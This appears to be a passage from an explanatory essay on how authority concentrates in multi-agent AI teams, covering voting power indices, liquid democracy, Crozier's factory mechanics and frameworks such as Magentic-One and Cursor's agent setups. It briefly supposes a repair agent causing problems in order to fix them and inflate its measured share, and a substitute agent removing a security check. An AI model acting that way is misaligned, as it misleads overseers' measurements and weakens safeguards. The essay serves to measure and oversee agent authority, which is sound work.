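Felsenthal and Machover object that the second assumption treats voters as "identical clones". Actual copies of a model could be even more alike than the workers in the second row, who share only a tendency and can disagree on a particular question. But copies may not always agree, since a language model's output is usually partly random and each copy may have seen different material. If the workers all voted the same way on 80% of questions and independently on the rest, the orchestrator would be pivotal in 0.2 × 3/4 = 15% of votes.

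Measuring each worker's power separately is misleading in the last row. If an investigator changes one worker's vote and leaves the other two alone, the result changes whenever the orchestrator disagrees with the workers, which is half the time if the orchestrator and the shared model are each as likely to vote yes as no. Each worker therefore looks twice as powerful as it did when the workers voted independently. But the three workers always vote the same way, so the shared model's judgement decides every question. A list of powers by agent would wrongly show three equal deciders.

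A bloc's score also isn't necessarily the sum of its members' separate scores. Felsenthal and Machover imagine France, West Germany and Belgium agreeing always to vote together in the 1958 Council. The three countries' separate values of ψ add up to 0.8125, but the bloc's value is 0.75. An investigator who finds that several agents always agree has to treat them as one voter and redo the calculation.

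Panel size is a lesser problem. Twenty agents can form 1,048,576 groups, as Kempinski and Kachman (2025) note in *InfluenceNet*, and the number doubles with each additional agent. They trained a neural network to estimate both indices, using values they had approximated from 10,000 random samples. For a plain vote with small whole-number weights, an exact answer remains feasible for much larger panels, because one can count how many groups reach each total without listing them.

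### Do votes behave like coin tosses?

Voting power indices look like mathematical definitions, but they depend on a statistical model of how people vote, as Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) argue in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model behind the Banzhaf index on real elections. (They set the Shapley-Shubik index aside, because its inventors meant it to measure a member's share of the spoils of winning.)

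If *n* people vote by tossing coins, the share of yes votes has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. With a million voters, that share would usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. Under this model, margins shrink in proportion to *n*^−0.5. If the size of the electorate made no difference, the exponent would be 0. For US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. A state with 100 times as many voters as another would have a tenth of its margin under the coin-toss model, but about half under the fitted curve. The exponents for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

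In a simulation, Gelman and colleagues took the presidential votes of congressional districts, removed each year's national swing and combined the districts at random into imaginary states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value. This showed that real elections differ from the coin-toss model because people in the same state, region or country shift together. Workers that run on the same AI model are an extreme case of this.

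Felsenthal and Machover distinguish actual power from a priori power, the part that comes from the decision rule alone. Isolating that part means ignoring everything else, including alliances, preferences and diplomatic skill. With no other information, every split of the voters into yes and no is equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin, though they do not claim that real voters behave this way. They compare a priori power to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful and isn't meant to. In their view, its main use is in designing and judging rules. It is also a benchmark, because comparing it with actual power shows how much of actual power comes from factors other than the rule.

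The Council itself had such a gap between rule and practice. Under the Luxembourg Compromise, an informal agreement of 1966, the Commission would postpone a decision if any member felt that very important interests were at risk. On an extreme reading, this gave every country a veto, and Luxembourg as much power as France. Antonakakis and colleagues leave it out of their indices because it was a political declaration that did not amend the treaty. That is reasonable for describing the treaty, but anyone asking which countries could stop a law in 1970 would have to include it.

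Gelman and colleagues reply that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model in which every voter has the same standing but votes are correlated is just as general. They accept a priori rules but want them to be right on average in the real world.

Their argument seems the stronger one for agent panels. Ignoring what one knows about the voters makes most sense when issues and interests will change unpredictably for decades, as in the Council, but the designer of an agent panel knows from the start which model each member runs on. An index of zero, like Luxembourg's, still holds under any assumption about behaviour, because no combination of votes lets that member change the outcome. A positive index is less secure, since the orchestrator's index was 50% and its actual power fell to nothing once the workers voted alike.

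*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports that when people bargained in supervised online chat rooms, two standard indices reflected the power of blocks of votes, whereas other indices and simple proportionality did not. The experiment's design reduced or eliminated political forces other than vote trading. The result therefore supports the claim that the indices can measure what votes are worth by themselves, but it does not address the correlations that Gelman and colleagues found.

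### Delegation in the Pirate Party

The treaty fixed each member's votes in the EEC, whereas members of Germany's Pirate Party started with one vote each and could transfer it to one another. The party used an online platform called LiquidFeedback to gather members' opinions, for instance when developing its programme. Members could vote directly or delegate their vote to another member, who could pass it on again. A delegation could cover everything, one subject area or a single issue, and members could withdraw it at any time. The system is an example of liquid democracy, or delegative democracy.

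Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed daily copies of the platform's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The data cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Votes were public under pseudonyms, so the researchers could follow individual members over time.

A few members came to hold many votes. Most voters had received no delegations, while 38 had more than 100 at some point. Kling and colleagues call those with a large share of the delegations super-voters. The Gini coefficient of delegations received rose over the period. Changes in the number of active users may have affected it, but other figures also indicate growing concentration. Mutual delegations became rarer, as did delegations among a member's own contacts. The network came to look less like groups of friends and more like many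 ordinary members delegating to a few super-voters.

Nobody appointed the super-voters, and shared opinions explain little of their rise. Before one member delegated to another, the two had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random members. Activity made a larger difference. Members who received delegations had voted a median of 64 times, compared with 42 for those who delegated and 8 for all voters. Kling and colleagues conclude that delegates acted largely independently of the members whose votes they cast. Some members thought super-voters made the system undemocratic, and many users became inactive during the dispute.

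Chains of delegation also make it harder to say who holds a vote. Suppose A delegates to B, and B passes both votes to C. C then casts three votes and B casts none, but B can redirect two of C's votes at any moment, and A can redirect one. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2020), a theoretical paper, proposes an index that measures the influence of delegators as well as of those who vote. Agents that hand decisions to one another could create the same chains, and an investigator would need the record of hand-offs to see the influence of an agent in B's position.

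### Power held and power used

Kling and colleagues measured both whether a member could decide a vote and whether the member's votes changed the result. A member has *potential* power over a vote if the proposal would pass with the member's votes in favour and fail with them against. A member has *exercised* power if removing those votes from the count would reverse the actual result.

Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, and the other members cast 380 votes for it and 220 against. A super-voter has 100 votes. If she votes yes, the proposal gets 480 of 700, or 69%, and passes. If she votes no, it gets 54% and fails, so she has potential power. Without her it would get 63% and fail, so she exercises her power only if she votes yes.

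Potential power grew roughly in line with the number of votes a member held, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, members with the power to decide a vote reversed the result in 34% of cases. Without delegated votes, 84.9% of results would have been the same. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters use their power "wisely" and have a stabilising effect. Members who voted directly became more critical with experience, and their approval rate fell from about 80% to below 50%. With delegated votes included, the approval rate levelled off at about 70%, just above the two-thirds majority that proposals typically needed. Social pressure may be one reason, because everyone could see who had voted down a proposal.

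The figure of 34% should be compared with how often a super-voter would reverse results without showing any restraint. When she can decide a vote, one of her two options matches the result that would have occurred without her and the other reverses it, so tossing a coin would reverse the result half the time. If most of the proposals would have passed without her, a member who ignored her own weight and approved proposals at the average rate of 71% would reverse about 29% of the results. Members with more power used it relatively less often, which is better evidence of restraint, though the correlation was small (−0.26).

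Potential power is also the more relevant number for determining who decides. The super-voter in the example can save the proposal but chooses not to, so her choice settles the outcome even though her exercised power is zero. Kling and colleagues regard potential power as the measure to watch because they see no reason to assume that restraint will last. The 84.9% figure has a different limitation, which is that it compares the actual results with votes in which everyone who delegated did not vote. Some of those members might have voted if they had been unable to delegate.

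The platform also offered an unusual chance to test the indices, because members' weights changed constantly over thousands of votes. Both indices underestimated super-voters' potential power. For average power at each number of votes, the squared error was 1.320 for Banzhaf and 0.903 for Shapley-Shubik. Kling and colleagues then replaced the assumption that yes and no are equally likely with members' real tendency to approve. When members were still assumed to vote independently, this raised the Banzhaf-type index's error to 2.220. Giving all members the same probability of approving a given proposal, drawn from the observed distribution, reduced the error to 0.627.

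These errors come from the same voting history that Kling and colleagues used to estimate the distribution, so they don't show how well the improved index would work on another platform. But they support the objection about correlated votes with data on individual voters, because knowing that members tend to vote yes together was more useful than knowing how often they vote yes.

### When delegation makes a group less accurate

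Whether delegation is good for a group depends partly on whether its questions have right answers. Suppose they do, and each of 101 members is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time, because individual errors mostly cancel out. If everyone instead delegates to one expert who is right 70% of the time, the group will be right only 70% of the time, even though each member chose someone more competent than themselves.

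Delegation can also help a great deal. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so delegating every decision to the expert is a large improvement. In small groups, there are too few votes for errors to cancel out. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and the group does better by delegating to the expert. With seven members the figure is 71%, and the group does slightly better by voting.

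Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia studied this trade-off in general. In their model, members of a social network can delegate only to acquaintances who are more competent than they are. They looked for a delegation rule that improves on direct voting in at least some networks and does no serious harm in any large one. They proved that no rule can do both if members choose delegates using only what they know about their own acquaintances. Under their assumptions, a central procedure can do both by using the whole network and limiting how many votes one delegate can collect. Concentration causes the harm, because once one delegate holds most of the votes, other voters can't offset that delegate's errors, even if the delegate is usually right.

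The calculation again assumes independent errors. If the 101 members were copies of one model and made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as one copy. The group would then lose no accuracy by delegating every decision to a better expert. Delegation reduces accuracy most among agents that think differently, so one would want to measure how often the agents make the same errors before limiting delegation.

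### Spreading the delegations

A delegate can accumulate votes even from members who would have been just as happy with someone else. LiquidFeedback let a member name only one delegate for a given issue. In *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), Gölz and colleagues propose that members name several people they trust and let an algorithm choose among them, keeping the largest number of votes held by any one person as small as possible.

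Suppose six members all name A as their delegate. Counting their own votes, A has seven votes and B has one, so A alone decides any majority vote. If three of the six would also accept B, the algorithm can send those three votes to B. A and B then have four votes each, so neither has a majority of the eight, and every member's vote is still with someone they trust. Gölz and colleagues also modelled a growing network in which new members prefer delegates who already have many votes. There too, giving members a second option kept the largest delegate's vote total much smaller.

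The method is deliberately neutral about the result of the vote and does not consider delegates' competence. It aims to make more voices heard, so any gain in accuracy is a side effect, and it could move votes from a good delegate to a worse one. Among AI agents, it could also even out the vote counts without spreading power. For example, if A and B are copies of the same model and always vote alike, their eight votes still reflect a single judgement.

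## French factory mechanics and power from being hard to replace

Someone with no votes or delegations can still have power if others depend on them for a job that nobody else can do. The French sociologist Michel Crozier found such a group in the factories that made Gauloises and Gitanes cigarettes for the French state. According to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024), Crozier began surveying these factories in 1956 and interviewed people at every level because he believed that even the lowest ranks had some room for manoeuvre. The mechanics who looked after the machines had no formal authority over production workers or foremen, but Crozier concluded that they held considerable power in the workshops.

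### The one thing the rules left open

In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, Crozier describes the workshops of three factories he studied, out of 14 run by a head office in Paris. Each workshop had a foreman, about a dozen mechanics and between 60 and 130 production workers. Each mechanic was solely responsible for the care of three machines and answered to the factory's technical engineer, not the foreman.

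Rules settled almost everything else, as Kuty (1997) explains in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*. Production norms came from Paris, and seniority determined who worked at which machine. Production workers could not hope to become mechanics or foremen. Even the director, who held nearly all the formal authority in a factory, had little to decide. He could grant a day off, but he could not choose his staff, dismiss them or give them a meaningful promotion.

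Machine breakdowns were the exception, because no central rule limited the mechanic's discretion in repairing them. The rules required only that a mechanic make the repair. Production workers received full pay only if they reached 85% of the norm, and their pay was cut automatically even when a broken machine had caused the shortfall. If two of his three machines stopped at once, the mechanic could choose which operator would wait and perhaps lose money.

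The mechanics protected this position by hiding the machines' plans and teaching one another the tricks of the trade on the job, so nobody could learn the work from a document. Some foremen might have been able to make repairs themselves, but the mechanics vigorously opposed this, citing the regulations. They also led the factory's unions.

The mechanics' power therefore depended on the rule that only they could make repairs, which kept out competitors, and on the lack of rules about how to make them, which left the mechanics free to choose. Crozier emphasises the lack of rules in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the same book. He argues that when rules make nearly everything predictable, the few people who control a remaining uncertainty gain power over everyone it affects. He adds that such power "increases in direct ratio to its rarity". The resulting frustration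 leads to demands for more rules, which can make the remaining uncertainties even more valuable.

The interviews fit this account, but they are indirect evidence. Relations between production workers and foremen were friendly and rather indifferent, as one would expect if foremen had little influence. Relations between mechanics and foremen were openly bad. About half the mechanics judged the foremen's competence very harshly, and some saw no use for them. Production workers were more guarded about the mechanics. Three quarters said they got on well with their own mechanic, but fewer were as positive about mechanics in general. Kuty takes this as a sign of hostility that was hard to express.

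Answers to a more direct question seem to contradict Crozier. When the researchers asked which function was most important for running the factory, 29% of production workers named the director and only 2% named the mechanics. No foreman named the mechanics, and only 13% of the mechanics named themselves. People may have answered a question about the whole factory by thinking of its hierarchy, whereas the mechanics' power was local and, in Crozier's words, hidden and illegitimate. If so, asking participants who matters is a poor way to find this kind of power. But Crozier may also have overstated the mechanics' power, which would explain the same answers.

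Comparing the small groups around individual mechanics could have helped to settle this by showing whether some operators lost more pay or had more trouble because of how their mechanic behaved. Crozier regretted that he couldn't make this comparison. His team had underestimated how important individual mechanics were and had based the study's design on the organisation chart, so it interviewed half of the mechanics and one production worker in six without matching the two samples.

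### From mechanics to departments

In *Actors and Systems*, Crozier and Friedberg (1980) later generalised from this case. They call uncertainty the basic resource in any bargaining, and say that those who control most of the crucial uncertainties get the upper hand. Some uncertainties come from the technology or the market. Others are artificial, such as who has authority or who receives information, and an organisation can use these to counterbalance the first kind. A rule allowing foremen in the tobacco factories to make simple repairs would have been one such attempt.

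Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, turned the idea into a theory about departments. They treated an organisation as a system of interdependent departments and looked for the source of power in the division of labour instead of in relations between superiors and subordinates. A contingency here is something one department needs that depends on what another department does.

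Ahituv and Carmi (2007) summarise the theory's three factors in a study of power and information. A department gains power if it deals well with uncertainty, is central to the organisation, and has employees who are hard to replace. For example, a sales department in an unpredictable market gains power if it can win steady orders, because the factory then knows what to produce. If it can't do anything about the unpredictability, other departments have no reason to depend on it.

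The mechanics score highly on all three factors. They fixed breakdowns, their work kept production going, and nobody else was able or allowed to do it. This makes them a good illustration but a weak test, because when all three factors are high, the case can't show which matters most.

Hinings, Hickson and colleagues tested the theory three years later in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). To show which factor matters most, such a test has to include departments that score high on one factor and low on another. It also has to measure power by more than reputation, because people asked to name who had power in Crozier's factories might have left out the mechanics.

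*The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power* (Saunders, 1990) later compared the original theory with a modified version, using questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. In the modified version, how much the factors contribute to power depends on whether a department controls the contingencies. The results partially supported the modified version. The modification also makes sense for the mechanics. If head office had dictated the order and timing of every repair, the factory would have depended on the mechanics just as much, but they would have had far less to bargain with.

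### Bottlenecks without authority

The same distinction applies to computer systems. A bottleneck is a component that work must pass through and whose capacity limits the whole system. Lead agents in AI frameworks can become bottlenecks, but a component can delay the whole system without making any decisions.

The simplest model of a queue shows how large the delay can be. Requests arrive at random, on average λ per minute. One component handles them one at a time, on average μ per minute when it is busy, and the time each request takes also varies at random. If λ is smaller than μ, the mean time a request spends in the system, including the wait, is

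*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

Suppose the component can handle 10 requests a minute. With 5 arrivals a minute, each request takes 1/(10 − 5) = 0.2 minutes on average. With 9 arrivals a minute, it takes 1/(10 − 9) = 1 minute, which is five times as long even though arrivals have less than doubled. The work itself takes 0.1 minutes per request in both cases, and the rest is waiting.

If the component serves requests in order of arrival, it delays everyone without making any decisions. Suppose instead that half the requests come from agent A and half from agent B, and the component always serves A's waiting requests first but finishes any request it has already started.

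| Arrivals per minute | Mean time, all requests | A's requests | B's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 minutes | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 1 minute | 0.26 | 1.74 |

The order the component chooses barely matters when it has time to spare. When it is busy, B's requests take almost seven times as long as A's. A bottleneck therefore makes discretion over the order of work more valuable, though it doesn't create that discretion. The mean delay over all requests is the same whether the component is neutral or favours A, so an investigator who looks only at the mean can't distinguish the two cases.

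An investigator can learn more by comparing the order in which requests arrive with the order in which the component handles them. If the orders differ, the investigator should check whether a written rule explains the difference. A component that follows the designer's priority list is carrying out the designer's decision. If no rule explains the order and the component is an agent that can read the requests, the agent is probably deciding the order.

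Deadlines complicate this a little. Suppose the component handles every request in full, even late ones, but a result counts only if it is ready within two minutes of the request's arrival. In a queue served in order of arrival, the chance that a request takes longer than *t* minutes is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*). At 9 arrivals a minute, about 14% of requests would miss the deadline, and at 5 almost none would. The slow component affects the outcome because some results come too late to count, but it has no effective authority because it doesn't choose which ones. Whoever set the deadline and the component's capacity had more influence.

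### Exceptions and blocked work in an agent log

Each of the three factors in Hickson and colleagues' theory suggests something to measure in a team of AI agents. These measurements identify the agents that the team depends on, and an investigator can then check how much discretion those agents have.

One can measure coping with uncertainty by the share of exceptions that each agent resolves. An exception is an event that the normal procedure doesn't cover, such as a failed test, a broken tool or contradictory instructions. Suppose five agents, including a repair agent, work on 50 programming tasks, and 40 exceptions block an agent's work. If the repair agent resolves 28 of them, its share is 70%. An exception should count as resolved only when the blocked agent can continue and the same problem doesn't return.

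The repair agent could also raise its share by causing problems and then fixing them, so the investigator should record where each exception began. Counting exceptions also gives them equal weight, although restarting a tool matters far less than deciding which of two contradictory instructions to follow. Crozier's argument also suggests that if the designer adds rules for every routine decision, the agent that handles the remaining exceptions may become more powerful even though there are fewer of them to count.

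One can measure centrality as the share of workflows that stop without the agent. The investigator traces each finished task back through the work it relied on, removes the agent's contributions and checks whether the task could still have finished. If the repair agent took part in 45 of the 50 tasks but was necessary for only 24, its share is 48%. The program that saves the team's files would score 100%, since no task can finish without it. A high score on this measure but not on the others is typical of a bottleneck.

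The calculation can also exaggerate how necessary an agent is, because a log records who did the work but not who else could have done it. A log from the tobacco factories would have shown mechanics making every repair, even if some foremen could have made them too.

### The substitution test

To find out how hard an agent is to replace, one has to replace it. The investigator gives the team the same tasks under three conditions: with the original agent, with a substitute and with the role left empty. If *P* is the team's performance in each condition, the replacement loss is

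(*P*(original) − *P*(substitute)) / (*P*(original) − *P*(empty))

The loss is 0 if the substitute does as well as the original and 1 if the team does no better than with nobody in the role. The formula makes sense only if leaving the role empty clearly reduces performance. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so each condition needs several runs.

Suppose the team completes 80% of its tasks with the repair agent and 40% with no one in that role. With a new agent that has the same instructions and tools but not the repair agent's memory or notes, the team completes 50%. The replacement loss is (80 − 50)/(80 − 40), or 75%. With a second substitute that also receives the memory and notes, the team completes 76%, so the loss is only 10%. Most of the repair agent's advantage therefore comes from its unshared memory and notes, which are the equivalent of the mechanics' hidden plans. Moving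 the notes to a shared folder would probably make the agent much easier to replace.

In one respect, an AI agent is much easier to replace than a mechanic, because one can immediately run another copy of the same model. If the copy does worse, it must lack something the original had, which could be private memory or an exclusive permission, such as being the only agent allowed to change a certain file. Such permissions correspond to the rule that kept foremen away from the machines. Teammates may also be in the habit of turning to a particular agent. To test this, one can give a copy the original's memory and permissions, and run it once under the old name and once under a new one. If the team does worse only under the new name, the other agents' expectations are part of what makes the original hard to replace.

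A small replacement loss does not prove that an agent had little authority. When two instructions conflict, the repair agent might remove a feature, while its substitute keeps the feature and removes a security check. If the performance score counts only completed tasks, both agents score the same and the replacement loss is 0, although the team has produced two different programs. An investigator therefore needs to compare the team's decisions in each condition as well as its performance. A large replacement loss does not prove authority either, since an agent that holds the only password to a database and opens it for anyone who asks might have a loss of 1 without making a single decision.

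## Lead agents in working AI frameworks

Software frameworks for building agent teams start the agents and pass messages between them. Many frameworks give one agent several exclusive permissions, such as assigning work and ending the run. How much that agent really decides depends on which permissions it has and on who prepares the material it reads.

### A manager that picks the next speaker

AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft, has a group chat in which several agents share one conversation. In each round, a manager picks an agent, requests a message from it and sends that message to all the others. The chat ends when it reaches its maximum number of rounds or an agent sends a closing phrase.

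Developers choose how the manager picks the next agent. It can go through the agents in a fixed order, pick at random, ask a person, or ask a language model that reads the conversation and a short description of each agent. Messages pass through the manager under every setting, so a message graph always shows it at the center. But with a fixed order, the manager makes no choices, so it has no effective authority.

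When a language model picks the next speaker, the manager controls who does the next piece of work, but it has none of the other four kinds of control directly. It doesn't hide messages or approve answers. Its choice of speaker can still determine the answer. If the chat includes a programmer and a tester, and the manager never calls on the tester, the programmer's first version stands, and the log won't include the objections the tester would have raised.

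### An orchestrator with a plan and a progress record

Microsoft also used AutoGen to build the system in *Magentic-One* (2024), which handles open-ended tasks involving websites and files. Its Orchestrator directs four agents called WebSurfer, FileSurfer, Coder and ComputerTerminal. According to *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025), ComputerTerminal has no language model, so only three of the four can exercise any judgement. A run goes as follows:

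1. The Orchestrator fills in a fact sheet with the facts it has, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses.
2. It writes a plan, based on the fact sheet and a description of each worker.
3. It picks a worker for the next part of the plan.
4. The worker uses its tools and reports back.
5. The Orchestrator updates its record of progress and picks the next worker. If several rounds pass without progress, it reflects on the failure and writes a new plan.
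6. When the plan is complete, it writes the final answer.

The Orchestrator therefore controls the choice of task, the assignments, the final answer and the end of the run. It also evaluates whether its own plan is working. A worker can point out problems with the plan only in its reports.

Control over information is more divided. *AgentX* (2025), which ran Magentic-One alongside other designs, explains that every worker receives the fact sheet and the plan, but workers pass on only their reflections on what their tools returned. If WebSurfer reads ten pages and reports on two, the Orchestrator bases its decision on those two. The Orchestrator's only information about the workers is their descriptions, so the developer who wrote those descriptions influences which worker gets which job.

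*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system with a similar Orchestrator, where the user must approve new plans. This gives the user formal authority over the plan, though not necessarily effective authority.

### A lead agent with parallel helpers

Anthropic's research system, which the company described in 2025, answers questions that require a lot of searching. A lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and combines their findings, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. The lead agent can start more subagents if there are gaps. A separate step at the end adds the citations.

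Each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic writes, in a passage of its post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the subagents explore different aspects of a question "before condensing the most important tokens for the lead research agent". The system can therefore cover more material than would fit in one agent's context window, but the lead agent writes the answer mostly from summaries of sources it hasn't read.

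| Kind of control | AutoGen's group chat | Magentic-One | Anthropic's research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which task | The user and the agents, in conversation | Orchestrator | Lead agent |
| Who does it | Manager | Orchestrator | Lead agent |
| What others see | Whoever is speaking | Orchestrator and workers | Lead agent and subagents |
| Which answer | Nobody in particular | Orchestrator | Lead agent |
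| When work stops | The designer's limit, or an agent's closing phrase | Orchestrator | Lead agent |

The table shows formal authority. In Magentic-One and Anthropic's system, one agent has almost all of it, and the workers can influence the result mainly through what they report. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that such systems are less effective for tightly interdependent work such as coding, where one agent's change can break another's. Developers at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had this problem with much larger teams of agents.

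### Locks, planners and an integrator at Cursor

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor first ran its coding agents without a leader. The agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each one checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

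The lock was a bottleneck because an agent that forgot to release it could halt the other 19. Holding the lock did not give that agent decision authority, since it hadn't chosen which tasks went ahead.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but no leader emerged among the agents, which all had equal status. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for a whole feature.

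The next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers completed tasks and submitted their changes without coordinating with one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. The planners controlled what the team worked on and the judge controlled when it stopped, while workers chose among the available tasks. Hundreds of agents organized this way spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code.

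Cursor had also created an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers' changes. Lin says it created more bottlenecks than it solved, because workers could already handle conflicts themselves. The integrator had formal authority over what entered the shared code, but, unlike the factories without their mechanics, the team worked better without it. Removing the integrator moved the decision to accept a change from one agent to hundreds.

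Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases* summarises a later Cursor report on a system in which a root planner delegates to subplanners and workers. If each subplanner can divide its own area as it likes, the root planner may have little control over most individual tasks. Counting only the root planner's assignments would miss the decisions that subplanners make.

Lin's account is useful because it includes designs that failed, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The developers changed roles, models and instructions during the project, and Lin thinks the instructions mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. Different instructions might have made the equal agents less cautious without adding planners.

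### Serial collapse in Kimi K2.5

Cursor's equal agents avoided responsibility, but an orchestrator can have the opposite problem and do everything itself. The Chinese company Moonshot AI encountered this while training a model to run teams of subagents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls it serial collapse, in which the orchestrator can start subagents but reverts to working alone. A post on Moonshot's Kimi website calls this a common failure and says a team can have up to 100 subagents.

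Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Only the orchestrator learned. The subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, because a good or bad final answer doesn't reveal which agent was responsible for it. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

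The term r(parallel) rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which counteracts serial collapse. On its own, it would encourage the orchestrator to start many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term r(finish) therefore rewards completed subtasks. The last term measures the quality of the result. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the quality of the result affected the reward.

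Moonshot also limited runs by "critical steps" instead of total steps. The count goes stage by stage, adding the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent working at that stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (S(main, *t*) + maxᵢ S(sub *i*, *t*))

Suppose a task takes 40 steps. An orchestrator working alone uses 40 critical steps. If it takes 4 steps and runs four subagents in parallel for 9 steps each, the total is still 40, but the critical steps fall to 4 + 9 = 13. If one subagent takes 33 steps and the other three take 1 each, the critical steps are 4 + 33 = 37. The orchestrator therefore gains little from starting subagents unless it divides the work fairly evenly among them.

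On searches that cover many items, the trained team was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its score on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

The reward spreads work, but not necessarily authority. In the example with four equal subagents, the orchestrator takes 10% of the steps and each subagent takes 22.5%. By share of steps, the effective number of agents rises from 1 to 1/(0.1² + 4 × 0.225²), or about 4.7. A monitor that counted steps would therefore show a large drop in concentration, even though the orchestrator still decides how many subagents to start, what each should do and how to use the results.

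### What a central coordinator adds

Developers' accounts can't separate the effect of a leader from that of simply having more agents. Kim and colleagues come closer, because they gave every design the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Alongside a single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
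- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another in rounds.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the work, checks what comes back and combines it.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, and workers can also exchange some messages directly.

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the change in average success compared with a single agent.

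| Task | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Step-by-step planning | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Most of the improvement on the financial task came from dividing up the research, and the orchestrator added little to what debate achieved. Agents that never communicated did 57% better than a single agent, and those that debated did 74.5% better. Centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for debating teams.

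The planning logs show how the centralised design did harm. To craft a wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to make the wall. The division of labour changed what the team did, so the example is evidence about authority as well as performance. But the orchestrator may not be solely responsible, since the designers had given it a team and the job of dividing work among them.

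The 17.2-fold error amplification in independent teams is an estimate, based on the text in the logs, of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. It doesn't mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents. On average, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of coordination.

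Checking does seem to reduce particular errors, such as context omissions, where an agent overlooks something the team has already established. The omission rate was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised ones and 8.3% in centralised ones. The decentralised teams, whose agents debate without a leader, achieved most of this reduction, so the benefit probably comes more from having someone check the work than from having one agent in charge.

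An independent team and a centralised team also have nearly the same graph, with every worker linked only to the centre. However, the centralised team's orchestrator can reject work, which the independent team's aggregator can't do.

Another experiment varied the models within centralised teams doing web research. With models from all three companies, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator even beat a team in which every model was strong, by 0.42 to 0.32. This suggests that ability is more useful in the workers, but does not establish that the workers made the important decisions. The same result would occur if the orchestrator made every decision but finding the right page was harder than choosing between reports.

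### Matching the team to the task

Kim and colleagues' most robust finding was that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. Once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%, adding more agents tended to reduce performance. Results from more recent models partly agree. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building software, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons.

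*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) proposes that a leader adds nothing when agents can reach the answer by talking among themselves, but helps when the team could do better and doesn't without direction. The small gap between debate and central control in financial analysis fits the first situation, and Cursor's cautious, equal-ranked agents may have been in the second.

The problem can also lie in how agents handle information. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a resource. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results. For group food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped, and this required no leader.

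Lattimer, Chong and colleagues at Northeastern and Stanford (2026) tested team structure more directly in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, organising the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points in an environment called ProgramLab. Because the agents were the same, their ability can't explain the difference. But the gain doesn't show whether separate teams have more deciders than one large group. Each team could have its own dominant agent, or one agent could dominate the group of ten.

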